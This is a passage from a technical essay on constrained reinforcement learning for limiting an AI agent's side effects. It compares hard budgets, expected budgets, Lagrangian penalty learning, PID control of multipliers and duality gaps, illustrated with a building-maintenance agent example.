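The equation for V needs a known distribution of gains and a small number of states. Most agents have neither and have to learn by trial and error. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the remaining budget z to what the agent observes. It starts at the full budget and falls by the amount each step uses (the formula also allows for discounting). While z is zero or more, the agent receives its normal task score. Once z is negative, it receives a large penalty at every further step instead. In theory the penalty is infinite, and the best policy satisfies the budget with probability one. In practice,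 an algorithm can't learn from infinite numbers, so the paper uses a large finite penalty n and proves that the solution approaches the right one as n grows. At any finite n, a big enough reward could still make an overrun worthwhile. The method changes the environment and not the learning algorithm, so a designer can use it with almost any algorithm. The starting budget is also just another input, so one policy trained on randomly chosen budgets can serve a range of them. In the paper on safe exploration, the same researchers used this to start training with a strict budget and loosen it gradually, and their experiments suggest that this can reduce violations during training.

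A *budgeted Markov decision process* also makes the budget an input, but it gives a weaker guarantee. In *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019), the policy receives a budget β at each step and chooses both an action and the next step's budget. The owner can change β while the agent is running to favour speed or safety without retraining. But β limits only the expected discounted cost. If one action has an expected cost of 0 and another a cost of 1, a policy with β = 0.3 can choose the second 30% of the time. Actual damage is not subtracted from the next step's budget, so an unlucky run can go well past the starting budget without violating the constraint. Carrara and colleagues also prove that the standard argument for convergence fails for their method, so repeated calculation is not guaranteed to settle on an answer, although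 it did in their own tests on a simulated dialogue system and a simulated driving task.

Sauté RL sets out the right problem for the owner whose pipes will burst, and solves it approximately. The budgeted process lets the owner adjust the trade-off but doesn't limit what happens in any particular building.

### What the guarantee costs

Planning well under a hard budget can be very difficult. McMahan and Zhu show this with the knapsack problem, in which a hiker chooses the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. The agent decides on one item at a time, earning the item's value as reward and using up budget equal to its weight, with a total budget equal to the bag's capacity. The best policy is then the best way to pack the bag. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the number of items grows, and most computer scientists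 believe none exists. Planning under an anytime budget is therefore also NP-hard, even with one state, two actions and no randomness.

The difficulty comes from the number of damage totals the agent might reach. If each quick job does 1 unit of damage, there are 101 totals and the problem is easy. If every job does a different amount, such as 0.3172 or 0.8846 units, 15 decisions can produce 2¹⁵ = 32,768 totals. On random problems of that size, McMahan and Zhu's exact method took about a minute, and each extra decision can double the number of totals.

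Rounding costs down to a coarser unit leaves fewer totals to track, because many merge into one. The agent then achieves at least the best value possible within the budget, but it may slightly exceed that budget because the rounded costs understate the real ones. With an allowance of 10% over the budget, this method solved 100-step problems in about two seconds. An owner who can't accept any overrun can plan with a smaller budget, so that the overrun stays within the real one. For a real budget of 100 and a 10% allowance, the planning budget would be about 91. In theory this could sacrifice a lot of value, but in the tests the two versions performed almost equally well.

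Two or more budgets make the problem much harder. An agent might have one limit on wear to the pipes and another on noise. McMahan and Zhu prove that with two limits it is NP-hard to find any policy that respects both, even a poor one, so no efficient method is likely to succeed in every case. An agent that can always choose an action that uses up none of its budgets, such as working carefully, can still stay within any number of them. Its only difficulty is using them well.

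*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives an efficient method that gets as close as desired to the best value under a single anytime constraint. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) extends this to a fixed number of constraints of different kinds, as long as each may be exceeded by a small amount ε. For example, a self-driving car could have an anytime constraint on fuel, a constraint on expected carbon dioxide emissions and a constraint on the probability of too much wear and tear. The 2025 paper also proves that no efficient method can do better in general unless P = NP, so an efficient method for several budgets must generally allow a small overrun.

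A small change in a hard budget can also cause a large change in the agent's performance. Suppose a single repair does 10 units of damage and saves 500 hours. The agent can do it with a budget of 10 but not with 9.9, so cutting the budget by 1% loses all 500 hours. McMahan and Zhu show that such jumps are a general feature of anytime budgets, and that they rule out the linear programming that researchers use for expected budgets. In the maintenance example, cutting the budget by one unit loses only about nine hours, because no single job uses much of it. An owner whose agent has a few large jobs to choose from, each doing a lot of damage, should find out how much damage each would do before setting the budget.

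### Meters outside the agent

Enforcing a budget is much easier than using one well. A program outside the agent can do it, even if the agent isn't told about the limit. Products for running AI agents already enforce spending limits this way. Anthropic's *Session budgets* (2026), part of the company's developer guide, describes a hard limit on what an agent may spend in one session. The platform adds up the cost of the model's tokens, web searches and running time at list prices, and stops sending requests to the model once the total reaches the limit. Parallel threads of work share the same budget.

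The platform checks the total between requests and lets any request that has already started finish, so a session with a 50-cent limit might end at 53 cents. This hardly matters for tokens, because the overrun is at most one request per thread, but it could matter a great deal for side effects, since one action can do a lot of damage. A strict meter would have to block any action that *might* exceed the budget, as McMahan and Zhu's construction does, which requires knowing the worst an action can do before the agent takes it.

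The limit also applies per session, and an agent that works for months may go through hundreds. When a developer sets up a deployment that starts sessions repeatedly, the platform copies the limit onto each one, so a $20 limit allows $20,000 over 1,000 daily sessions. To get a lifetime budget, the owner would have to keep a running total across sessions and reduce each new limit accordingly.

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a different tool. The developer tells the model how many tokens it has for a whole task, and the model sees a running countdown, which it uses to decide what to do first and to finish tidily. The budget is advisory, so nothing stops a model that misjudges it. (Experiments on how well models use such a countdown come later.)

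The maintenance agent shows why an owner would want both an outside meter and an agent that can see its remaining budget. With only the meter, the agent doesn't know the budget exists and accepts every quick job because each one brings a gain. It uses up all 100 units in the first 100 days and collects about 500 hours. If it can see its remaining budget but has no meter, it might collect 947 hours, but staying within the limit then depends on how well it has learned to plan. With both, the meter guarantees that the total stays within the limit, and bad planning can lose the owner only some of the gains.

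### When the budget runs out

Even a careful agent may have to turn down work at the end. The owner has to decide in advance what an agent should do once its budget is used up, and the right choice depends on whether the agent can carry on harmlessly. The maintenance agent can, because careful work uses none of its budget. It can do every remaining job carefully and lose only the extra gains from less careful work.

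Other agents have no such option. Stopping halfway through a repair might leave a valve open and flood the building. Turner's design deals with this inside the penalty, which compares doing nothing with acting up to a certain point *and then* doing nothing. If stopping halfway would be a disaster, the early steps of the plan already carry a large penalty. Castellano and colleagues calculate how much budget the agent has to hold back. For each state and action, they find the smallest remaining budget that is sure to be enough from there on:

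smallest budget = the largest value, over all possible next states, of (damage on the way there + the smallest budget needed from there).

Here damage is either 0 or 1 at each step, and the agent picks the best action available in each next state. Suppose climbing onto a roof does no damage but climbing down always scratches the wall once. Climbing up then needs a remaining budget of at least 1, so an agent with 0 left should stay on the ground. Castellano and colleagues prove that an agent is certain to stay within its budget if it avoids every action that needs more budget than it has left.

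McMahan and Zhu point out that some training methods end the run when the agent breaks its budget but let it keep the reward it has already earned. This gives the agent an incentive to finish with an action that earns a large reward and does great damage, since the only punishment is that the run ends. Blocking any action that would break the budget before it happens removes this incentive.

The owner can also let the agent ask for more budget. In Anthropic's system, a session that reaches its limit pauses, keeps its files and conversation, and continues automatically if someone raises the limit. This answers one of the best arguments for a penalty weight, the case of a repair on day 990 that would save 500 hours. An agent with no budget left can't make that repair, but it can ask the owner to decide whether the repair is worth one more unit of wear. The risk is that approval becomes a habit.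 If the owner grants ten more units whenever the agent asks, there is no longer a lifetime budget, and the pipes will still burst. Anthropic's system requires whoever raises the limit to enter a new total for the session, not an extra amount, so they at least have to state the whole figure they are accepting.

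## The case for learning the penalty from a stated limit

A third approach combines the stated limit of a budget with the simple rule of a penalty weight. The owner states the limit, and an algorithm searches for the penalty weight that keeps the agent's average side effects within it. The owner of the maintenance agent would enter a limit of 100 units of wear, and training would produce an agent that works quickly whenever the gain is above 9.

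### A limit on the average

The approach uses the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which adds one or more costs, each with its own limit, to an ordinary Markov decision process. With a single cost, the agent has to

maximise the expected sum of rₜ, subject to: the expected sum of cₜ ≤ B.

The standard reference is a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Its publisher, Routledge, says it covers a single controller with several objectives, such as minimising delays and maximising throughput. The formula matches the lifetime budget, except that B limits the expected total rather than the actual total. Most of the literature also discounts both sums.

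Limiting only the average makes the agent's job much easier. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) credits Altman with showing that, when the number of states is finite, some optimal policy depends only on the current state, although it may have to choose between actions at random. The agent therefore doesn't need a running total, which is why the maintenance agent could earn 950 hours with a penalty of 9 without keeping count. However, individual runs can end above the limit, and a discounted average would give little weight to the later years of a long deployment.

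### Counting visits

An agent can follow an enormous number of policies, and its total reward depends on them in a complicated way. The problem becomes much simpler if the planner describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s. These numbers form the policy's *occupancy measure*. (In the discounted version, a visit k steps ahead counts as γ to the power k.) The expected total reward is the sum of x(s, a) × r(s, a) over all states and actions, and the expected total cost is the same sum with c(s, a) in place of r(s, a).

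None of these numbers can be negative, and the agent must act in each state exactly as many times as it starts or arrives there. These conditions are also weighted sums, so the problem is a *linear programme*, which computers solve routinely. To turn the answer back into a policy, the planner divides x(s, a) by the total number of visits to s, which gives the probability of choosing a in that state.

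For the maintenance agent, sort the daily gains into ten bands, from 0–1 hours up to 9–10 hours. Each band comes up on about 100 of the 1,000 days. If xⱼ is the expected number of quick jobs in band j, the problem is to

maximise 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + … + 9.5x₁₀, subject to: x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀ ≤ 100, with each xⱼ between 0 and 100.

The best plan is to do all 100 quick jobs in the top band, for a gain of 950 hours. With a limit of 150, the agent would also do 50 quick jobs in the 8–9 band. If it sees only the band and not the exact gain, it has to toss a coin on days in that band.

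A second limit, such as one on noise, adds one more line to the programme, which is a large advantage over anytime budgets. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) describes two cases in which this advantage disappears. Even deciding whether any policy meets the limits is NP-hard if the owner doesn't allow the agent to choose at random, or if there are many limits and each has its own discount factor.

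A linear programme also needs a list of every state and the probability of every transition. Kushwaha and colleagues consider linear programming practical only for problems of moderate size. Nobody can list all the states and transition probabilities for a robot with a camera or an agent that reads email, so designers of these systems use a method that works with ordinary training.

### The Lagrangian

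The method starts by moving the limit into the score. For a policy π and a price λ of zero or more, the *Lagrangian* is

L(π, λ) = expected reward − λ × (expected cost − B).

If λ stays fixed, λB is a constant and doesn't affect which policy scores best. The remaining terms are the penalty formula, so a designer can use any standard training method to find the best policy for a given λ. In this setting, λ is called a *Lagrange multiplier*.

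Let D(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy can reach at penalty weight λ. D(λ) is never below the best reward available within the limit. A policy that keeps to the limit has an expected cost of at most B, so the last term either adds to its score or leaves it unchanged. Every λ therefore gives an upper bound on the reward the agent can achieve within the limit, and the lowest bound is the most informative.

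For the maintenance agent,

D(λ) = 50(10 − λ)² + 100λ.

The first term is what the agent earns in 1,000 days after subtracting a penalty of λ for each quick job, and the second adds back the penalty for the 100 jobs that the limit allows. The bound is 1,750 hours at λ = 5, 1,000 at λ = 8, 950 at λ = 9 and 1,000 again at λ = 10. The lowest bound, 950 hours, equals what an agent with a penalty of 9 collects.

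The difference between the lowest bound and the best reward within the limit is the *duality gap*. In many optimisation problems this gap is larger than zero, so even the best penalty weight gives only a rough estimate of the reward achievable within the limit. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, found no gap for CMDPs with a countable set of states. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved the same for continuous states and actions.

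### Why the gap is zero

Imagine a curve showing the best reward the agent can expect for each size of budget. Searching over penalty weights λ amounts to laying straight lines of slope λ against this curve from above. If the curve had a dent, no line could touch the bottom of it, and for budgets in the dent, even the lowest value given by the lines would be higher than the best reward the agent could expect.

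The curve of best expected reward against budget never falls below a straight line joining two of its points. For any two policies, some third policy has an occupancy measure halfway between theirs, so its expected reward and expected cost are also halfway between theirs. For a maintenance agent, the best policy gains an expected 487.5 hours with a budget of 50 and 1,387.5 hours with a budget of 150. Tossing a coin on the first morning to choose between these two policies has an expected cost of 100 and an expected gain of 937.5 hours. The best policy for a budget of 100 must do at least that well, and it gains 950.

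Expected budgets avoid the sudden jumps in performance that hard budgets can cause. With an expected budget of 9.9 units of damage, an agent can choose, with 99% probability, to do a repair that causes 10 units of damage and saves 500 hours, for an expected saving of 495 hours.

Paternain and colleagues' theorem assumes that rewards and costs are bounded and that *Slater's condition* holds, meaning some policy stays strictly below every limit. The maintenance agent satisfies this condition because careful work every day causes no wear. It wouldn't with a budget of 0, since no policy can cause less than zero wear.

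The theorem also assumes that the agent can use any policy, but a real agent can use only those its neural network can represent. Paternain and colleagues show that if the network can imitate every policy to within an error ε, the resulting loss is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ). Raising the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.999, so that the agent looks about ten times further ahead, makes this bound ten times looser. They acknowledge that commonly used networks often can't represent every policy, because many output only an average action and sometimes a spread around it.

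They tested the theory in a grid world with two bridges. The shortest path to the goal crosses an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. When they computed the exact best policy for each penalty weight, the gap shrank to almost zero. With only one training step per weight, the gap shrank more slowly, but the agent still learned the longer, safe route. With a very coarse description of the grid, the agent couldn't learn a successful policy.

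The result also depends on fixed transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the designer knows only a range for one of these probabilities and plans for the worst case. This creates a gap that closes only when the range shrinks to a single value. A gap of zero means only that the best achievable values match, so an agent trained with exactly the right penalty weight can still exceed the limit if several policies score equally well under that weight.

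### The dual update

To find the price, the algorithm trains the agent at the current λ, measures its cost and then adjusts λ:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − B)).

This is the *dual update*, and η is its step size. The penalty weight rises in proportion to the excess when the agent is over the limit and falls when the agent is under it, but never below zero.

If the maintenance agent starts at λ = 5 with a step size of 0.01, its expected cost is 500, which is 400 over the limit, so λ rises by 4 to 9. The expected cost is then 100, equal to the limit, so λ stops changing.

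This works in one step because each extra unit of λ lowers the expected cost by 100, and the step size, 0.01, is 1/100. With a step size of 0.005, λ would go from 5 to 7, 8 and 8.5, halving its distance from 9 each time. With 0.02, starting at 8.5, the expected cost is 150, so λ rises by 1 to 9.5. The expected cost there is 50, so λ falls back to 8.5 and keeps alternating between the two values. With 0.03, λ goes from 8.5 to 10 and then repeats the cycle 7, 13, 10 forever, with expected costs of 300, 0 and 0.

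The average cost is exactly 100 in both cycles. This holds for any cycle in which λ stays above zero, because the total excess must cancel out for λ to return to where it started. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more general version, in which an agent that keeps updating λ as it works will meet its limits on average in the long run. Overshooting loses little here, as the agent that alternates between 8.5 and 9.5 averages 937.5 hours instead of 950. But an owner who stops training after an arbitrary update and deploys the resulting agent may get one with an expected cost of 150.

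Designers don't know in advance how strongly the agent's side effects respond to the penalty λ, so they can't calculate the ideal step size. Paternain and colleagues' bound on the number of updates grows with the square of the distance between the starting penalty and the right one. A larger step reduces the number of updates but leaves λ further from the right value at the end. Measurement also adds noise. If the algorithm counts the quick jobs in one simulated run at λ = 9, the count has a standard deviation of about 9.5, so with a step size of 0.01 the noise moves λ by roughly 0.1 in a random direction. Averaging over 100 runs reduces this to about 0.01.

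### Oscillation and its remedies

Real agents learn gradually, which makes oscillation worse. Suppose each update moves the threshold that the maintenance agent uses only a tenth of the way towards the current λ. Both start at 5, with the step size of 0.01 that worked before. After five updates the expected cost has fallen to 88, but λ has climbed to 18.3, because it kept rising for as long as the cost was above 100. The agent's threshold follows it upwards, and for the next 13 updates the agent does no quick jobs. Then λ falls too far, and by the 25th update the expected cost is back to 227.

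Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain this behaviour in terms of control engineering. The dual update is an *integral* controller, which responds to the accumulated total of past errors. That total grows until the cost returns to the limit, so the penalty is highest at that point. In their experiments, λ peaked a quarter of a cycle after the cost did, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

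Their remedy is *proportional-integral-derivative* (PID) control, a standard technique in industry, which adds two terms:

λ = max(0, K_P × current excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × latest rise in cost).

The designer chooses K_P, K_I and K_D. The proportional term raises the penalty weight as soon as the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it as soon as the excess disappears. The derivative term raises the weight while the cost is climbing, even if the cost is still under the limit, and does not respond when the cost falls. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary dual update.

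In the gradual version of the maintenance example, a proportional term of 0.04 times the current excess is enough. The expected cost falls to 300, 180 and 112 over the first three updates, then dips to 58 before rising to 97 by the sixteenth.

Stooke and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move towards goals and incur a cost when they touch hazards. The ordinary dual update led to oscillation or slow overshoots in most environments. Adding a proportional term damped the oscillation for a four-legged robot that had to press buttons, at cost limits from 50 to 200, while keeping its reward high. Raising K_I alone also removed the oscillation, but λ then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. The derivative term stopped the cost from overshooting a limit of 200.

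Another remedy is to change λ much more slowly than the policy. Convergence proofs usually assume this, but Stooke and colleagues point out that the agent may then break the limit many times before the penalty takes full effect. Those violations would matter in a real building, though not in a simulator. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more elaborate controller that also estimates the disturbances acting on the cost and compensates for them. PID control and the ordinary dual update are special cases of it. So far it has been tested only in simulation, where it reduced oscillation.

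### How learned prices compare with the best fixed one

Spoor and colleagues, who found that results were sensitive to the fixed weight, also tested two automatic methods, the ordinary dual update and PID control without the derivative term. They trained each method ten times for every task and cost limit, with 35 million steps per run, and averaged the results over the last 5% of training. For comparison, they used the fixed weight that looked best for each limit after trying all 25.

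In four of the tasks, a small robot moves around a flat arena and must avoid certain areas or objects. The table gives the average reward, then the average cost.

| Task | Cost limit | Best fixed weight | Dual update | Proportional-integral control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circling | 10 | 43.4 / 3.9 | 42.4 / 9.6 | 41.3 / 4.1 |
| Reaching goals | 10 | 5.8 / 8.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / 27.5 |
| Pressing buttons | 10 | 0.3 / 11.4 | 0.5 / 7.8 | 3.8 / 15.6 |
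| Pushing a box | 10 | 0.9 / 11.9 | 0.6 / 8.9 | 2.0 / 10.7 |
| Circling | 25 | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 |
| Reaching goals | 25 | 23.8 / 25.5 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 24.7 / 30.8 |
| Pressing buttons | 25 | 3.8 / 14.1 | 5.6 / 26.7 | 5.4 / 24.9 |
| Pushing a box | 25 | 5.0 / 28.1 | 4.4 / 25.4 | 5.5 / 20.4 |

In the other four tasks, simulated animals and walking machines run as fast as they can without breaking a speed limit, with cost limits of 25 and 400. Across the 16 combinations of task and limit, the dual update kept the average cost within the limit in 12 and exceeded it by at most 11% in the rest. The fixed weights and the proportional-integral controller each succeeded in nine, and their misses were larger. The controller reached a cost of 27.5 against a limit of 10 when the robot had to reach goals. One fixed weight produced a cost of 506 against a limit of 400, while another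 produced a cost less than a fifth of its limit. Spoor and colleagues picked the fixed weights from smoothed curves and attributed at least one of the misses to the smoothing.

These figures favour the dual update if the goal is to stay near the limit. They aren't evidence that it earns the most reward, and Spoor and colleagues conclude that no method was consistently best, even within a single task. With a limit of 400, for instance, the fixed weights earned more than the dual update in all four running tasks, but broke the limit in three of them. The study is also a weak test of PID control because it used a single setting with a K_P of 0.0001, whereas Stooke and colleagues used 0.25 and 1.

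Results also varied a lot between repeats of the same experiment. For a simulated running cheetah with a limit of 400, the dual update gave an average cost of 315 with a standard deviation of 191, so some of the ten trained agents probably far exceeded the limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than they need. An owner who wants at most 100 units of wear might then enter 80, but choosing that margin brings back some of the guesswork the method is meant to remove.

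### A limit in the owner's own units

Choosing the step size also takes some guesswork, but a bad step size does less harm than a bad penalty weight. Ramirez and colleagues showed this with the classifier whose 20 fixed coefficients all missed its 70% target. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for a dual update, 15 of them hit the target. The five smallest missed it because λ grew too slowly to reach the right value before training ended. The classifiers that hit the target were 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the one whose fixed coefficient came closest.

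Ramirez and colleagues explain that a step size affects only how well the algorithm solves the owner's problem, whereas a penalty coefficient determines which problem it solves. The dual update also added little training time, about 5% for the classifier and less than 2% for the network that had to switch off half of its connections. They acknowledge that λ may oscillate, and that a model that meets a requirement on its training data may break it on new data. Fixed penalties have the second problem too.

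A stated limit also stays the same when the reward's units change. If an engineer starts recording the maintenance agent's gains in minutes instead of hours, the right penalty per unit of wear goes from 9 to 540, while the limit is still 100 units of wear. The step size needs rescaling too, and Stooke and colleagues offer a way to do this automatically by balancing the influence of reward and penalty on each training step. In their tests, learning was almost identical when they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10. With several limits, the algorithm keeps a separate penalty for each one and adjusts it by how far the agent is over or under that limit, so the owner doesn't have to weigh wear against noise.

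The multiplier also gives the owner information about the limit. If it never stops rising, that is often a sign that no policy can meet the limit, as Ramirez and colleagues point out. If it settles, its final value is the value of one more unit of budget, which economists call a *shadow price*. The maintenance agent's best expected gain under a budget of B is 10B − B²/200 hours. This is 950 for a budget of 100 and about 959 for a budget of 101, so the extra unit is worth about 9 hours, which matches λ. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that such predictions hold only for small changes. Doubling the budget to 200 would add 850 hours, not the 900 that λ = 9 implies. If the multiplier is zero, a slightly looser limit brings no gain.

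The same interpretation applies to resource use. *CLAUSE* (2025) describes a system of agents that answers questions by searching a network of linked facts, with separate limits on the size of the search, the number of steps and the number of tokens. Each limit has its own multiplier, and the token multiplier estimates how much accuracy an extra token would add.

The learned penalty lets the owner of the maintenance agent check the limit. Suppose training settles on a penalty of 9 hours per unit of wear, and a plumber reports that each unit takes only two hours to repair. If repair is the only harm, the limit of 100 is too strict, because the agent is passing up gains of almost nine hours to avoid two hours of work. If the pipes will burst soon after 100, the owner should keep the limit, knowing that one more unit of wear would gain about nine hours.

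## Whether some penalty reproduces every budget

For the maintenance agent, a penalty weight of 9 and an expected budget of 100 produce the same behaviour. If every budget had a matching penalty weight, an owner could choose between penalties and budgets on convenience alone. Whether a budget has one depends on the shape of the trade-off between reward and cost.

### When the right weight works

The maintenance agent's curve of expected gain against expected budget flattens steadily. Its slope at a budget of B is 10 − B/100, and if the agent's penalty weight λ equals that slope, it will average B quick jobs. A budget of 300 corresponds to λ = 7, and a budget of 500 to λ = 5.

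Ramirez and colleagues give a general condition under which a penalty reproduces a budget. Suppose a designer wants to minimise a loss, such as a model's error, while keeping a cost under a limit, and both are convex (bowl-shaped) functions of whatever the designer can adjust. If the best solution has a Lagrange multiplier, it also minimises the loss plus the multiplier times the cost. If the loss is strictly convex, with no straight stretches, it is the only solution that does. The designer still has to find the multiplier.

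### Three plans for a heating system

Suppose an agent must decide whether to leave an old heating system alone, patch it or replace it. The last three columns give each plan's utility minus λ times its impact.

| Plan | Impact | Utility | Score at λ = 0.12 | Score at λ = 0.10 | Score at λ = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch it | 5 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
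| Replace it | 10 | 1 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

With a budget of 5, the agent patches the system. No penalty weight leads to the same choice, because patching only beats leaving the system alone when λ is below 0.06, and at those weights replacing it scores higher still, at more than 0.4. An owner who starts with a heavy penalty and gradually lowers it will see the agent do nothing until λ falls to 0.1 and then replace the system, so the impact jumps from 0 to 10.

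No penalty weight makes the agent choose the patch, because the patch lies below the straight line from "leave it" to "replace it" on a plot of utility against impact. At an impact of 5, the line is at a utility of 0.5, but the patch offers only 0.3. If the patch had a utility of 0.6, it would lie above the line, and the agent would choose it at any weight between 0.08 and 0.12.

TurnTrout's lemma on the constrained and scaled rules states that a budget can select every plan that a penalty weight λ can, along with some others. If a plan wins at a given λ, it also wins under a budget equal to its impact, because any plan within that budget with a higher utility would have no larger a penalty and so would have beaten it at λ. The patch is a plan that only a budget can select, because its extra utility is too small to justify its impact at any λ.

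TurnTrout prefers penalties partly because they lead an agent to skip such plans, but here the agent skips the only plan within the owner's limit that does anything. The danger shrinks if the drastic plan has far more impact than the modest one. If replacing the system had an impact of 50, the agent would choose the patch at any λ between about 0.016 and 0.06. TurnTrout's buffer theorem relies on such a gap.

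### A smooth trade-off with the same problem

The problem also arises when there are infinitely many plans. Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which the designer can choose any number x between 0 and π/2. As x rises, the loss, cos x, falls and the cost, sin x, grows. If the cost must not exceed 0.5, the best choice is x = π/6, or about 0.524, where the loss is about 0.866.

A designer with a fixed weight c minimises cos x + c sin x instead. If c is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where the cost is 1, twice the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, where the cost is zero and the loss is at its maximum. If c = 1, both points are minima. No weight puts the minimum between them, whatever the limit.

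Knowing the correct Lagrange multiplier doesn't help. For a limit of 0.5 the multiplier is 0.577, and with that weight the right answer scores 1.155, the worst score of any x in the range. The score's slope is zero there, as the theory requires, but the point is a maximum, and the designer needs a minimum. Ramirez and colleagues add that a designer can't easily check for such a dent in advance, because that would require knowing the trade-off near the limit, which is the problem the designer was trying to solve.

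Gradient descent did find the right value of x at every limit tested when proportional-integral control adjusted the multiplier during training. Each run started with x = 0.5 and a multiplier of 0 and took 1,000 small steps. With the ordinary dual update, x either oscillated around the solution or got stuck at one end, depending on the limit.

The proportional term makes the difference because it responds quickly and pushes x back towards the limit from both sides, which no fixed multiplier does. Ramirez and colleagues note that using this term is equivalent to adding a penalty on the square of the violation, a standard technique called the augmented Lagrangian method. It works here because x moves in small steps. If the designer froze the final multiplier and solved the problem again, x would go to one end of its range.

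### Filling the dent with a coin toss

A constrained Markov decision process has no duality gap because the agent can choose between two policies at random, which fills any dent in the trade-off curve between impact and utility. If it tosses a fair coin to decide between leaving the heating system alone and replacing it, the average impact is 5 and the average utility is 0.5. That is better than patching the system, so under an expected budget of 5 the agent would never patch it.

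Meeting the limit on average doesn't help an owner with one building much. The heating system's impact will be either 0 or 10, so if the building can stand at most 5, the agent breaks the limit half the time. A company with 1,000 buildings and a limit on their total impact could reasonably accept the same random choice.

Even if the owner accepts randomness, a penalty weight can't produce the right amount of it. At λ = 0.1, leaving the system alone and replacing it both score 0, and so does any mixture of the two. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives a minimal example. An agent can stay safe and earn nothing, or take a step that earns a reward and leads to failure. With the discounting and the small risk allowed in the example, the best policy is to take the step 10% of the time. The agent always takes the step if the penalty for failure is below 10 and never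 takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability of taking the step scores the same, so a learning algorithm could settle on any of them.

This is because, as *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains, an ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that doesn't randomise. If every policy that doesn't randomise is wrong for the constrained problem, then even at the correct penalty weight some wrong policy must score as well as the right one.

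The maintenance agent avoided this only because its gains vary from day to day. Suppose every quick job saved exactly 4 hours. At any λ above 4 the agent would never work quickly, and at any λ below 4 it would work quickly on all 1,000 days. At λ = 4 it would be indifferent, so to average 100 quick jobs it would need a rule for breaking ties, such as working quickly with a one-in-ten chance each day. It would score just as well on average by drawing once on the first morning, with a one-in-ten chance of working quickly every day and otherwise never doing so. Both rules average 100 units of wear, but the daily draw usually produces between about 80 and 120 units, while the single draw puts 1,000 units on one building in ten.

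Randomising is also hard to defend to the people it affects. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives the example of a website that chooses at random what each customer sees, which raises questions of accountability, reproducibility and explanation. Controlled pseudorandom numbers would let engineers reproduce a decision, but they wouldn't explain it. McMahan's example is a self-driving car that changes lanes at random.

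The agent may not need much randomness, though. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) reports a result of Feinberg and Shwartz for problems with one limit, a known starting state and the same discount factor for reward and cost. In these problems, some optimal policy chooses at random in at most one state, and only between two actions. The maintenance agent with ten bands of gains, for example, had to choose at random in only one of them.

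An agent that counts its quick jobs doesn't need the coin. If each job saves 4 hours, it can do 100 and stop. It gains 400 hours, the same as the coin-tossing agent's average, and never exceeds the limit.

### Updating the weight during deployment

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues studied a problem in which no weighting of rewards picks out the right behaviour. A robot moves between a base and two regions it must monitor. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base.

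One solution is to choose between the two available moves with a fair coin at every step, which gives each place a third of the robot's time. Now replace the requirements with weights, so that the robot earns 1 for each step at the base, λ₁ for each step in the first region and λ₂ for each step in the second:

- If both weights are below 1, the robot spends half its time at the base, which is as much as it can, and neglects at least one region.
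- If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, it stays in the first region forever. If λ₂ is the larger, it stays in the second.
- If both weights are exactly 1, every step earns the same wherever the robot is, so every policy ties, including one that never visits the second region.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this by continuing to change the weights while the robot works. During training, without any dual updates, the robot learns what to do for every combination of weights, which it receives as part of its state. Once deployed, it works for a short period, compares the time it spent in each region with the requirement, raises the weight for any region it visited too little, and continues with the new weights. In their test, the robot switched abruptly between always staying in the first region and always leaving it. Neither policy meets the requirements by itself, but over all the periods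 together the robot spent a third of its time in the first region.

As long as the weight never hits zero, it is proportional to the shortfall so far. It therefore acts as a memory, which makes this remedy a form of state augmentation. The updates must also continue for as long as the agent works, because freezing the weight at any moment leaves a policy that fails to meet some requirement.

The guarantee covers long-run averages, which can differ from a lifetime total. Suppose the maintenance agent saves exactly 4 hours with every quick job. Each day, it adds 0.9 to λ if it worked quickly and subtracts 0.1 if it didn't, so λ is stable when one job in ten is quick. Starting from λ = 0, the agent works quickly for five days, until λ reaches 4.5. It then waits for λ to fall below 4, and from then on does one quick job every ten days. After 1,000 days it has done 104 quick jobs, four over the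 budget. With adjustments a tenth as large, it would do about 140, because λ takes longer to climb to 4. These overruns would hardly affect the average over a million days, but they could matter a great deal in a building whose pipes burst soon after 100 quick jobs. Starting λ at 4 would remove most of the overrun, but an owner who knew to do that would already know the right penalty.

### Charging only for overspending

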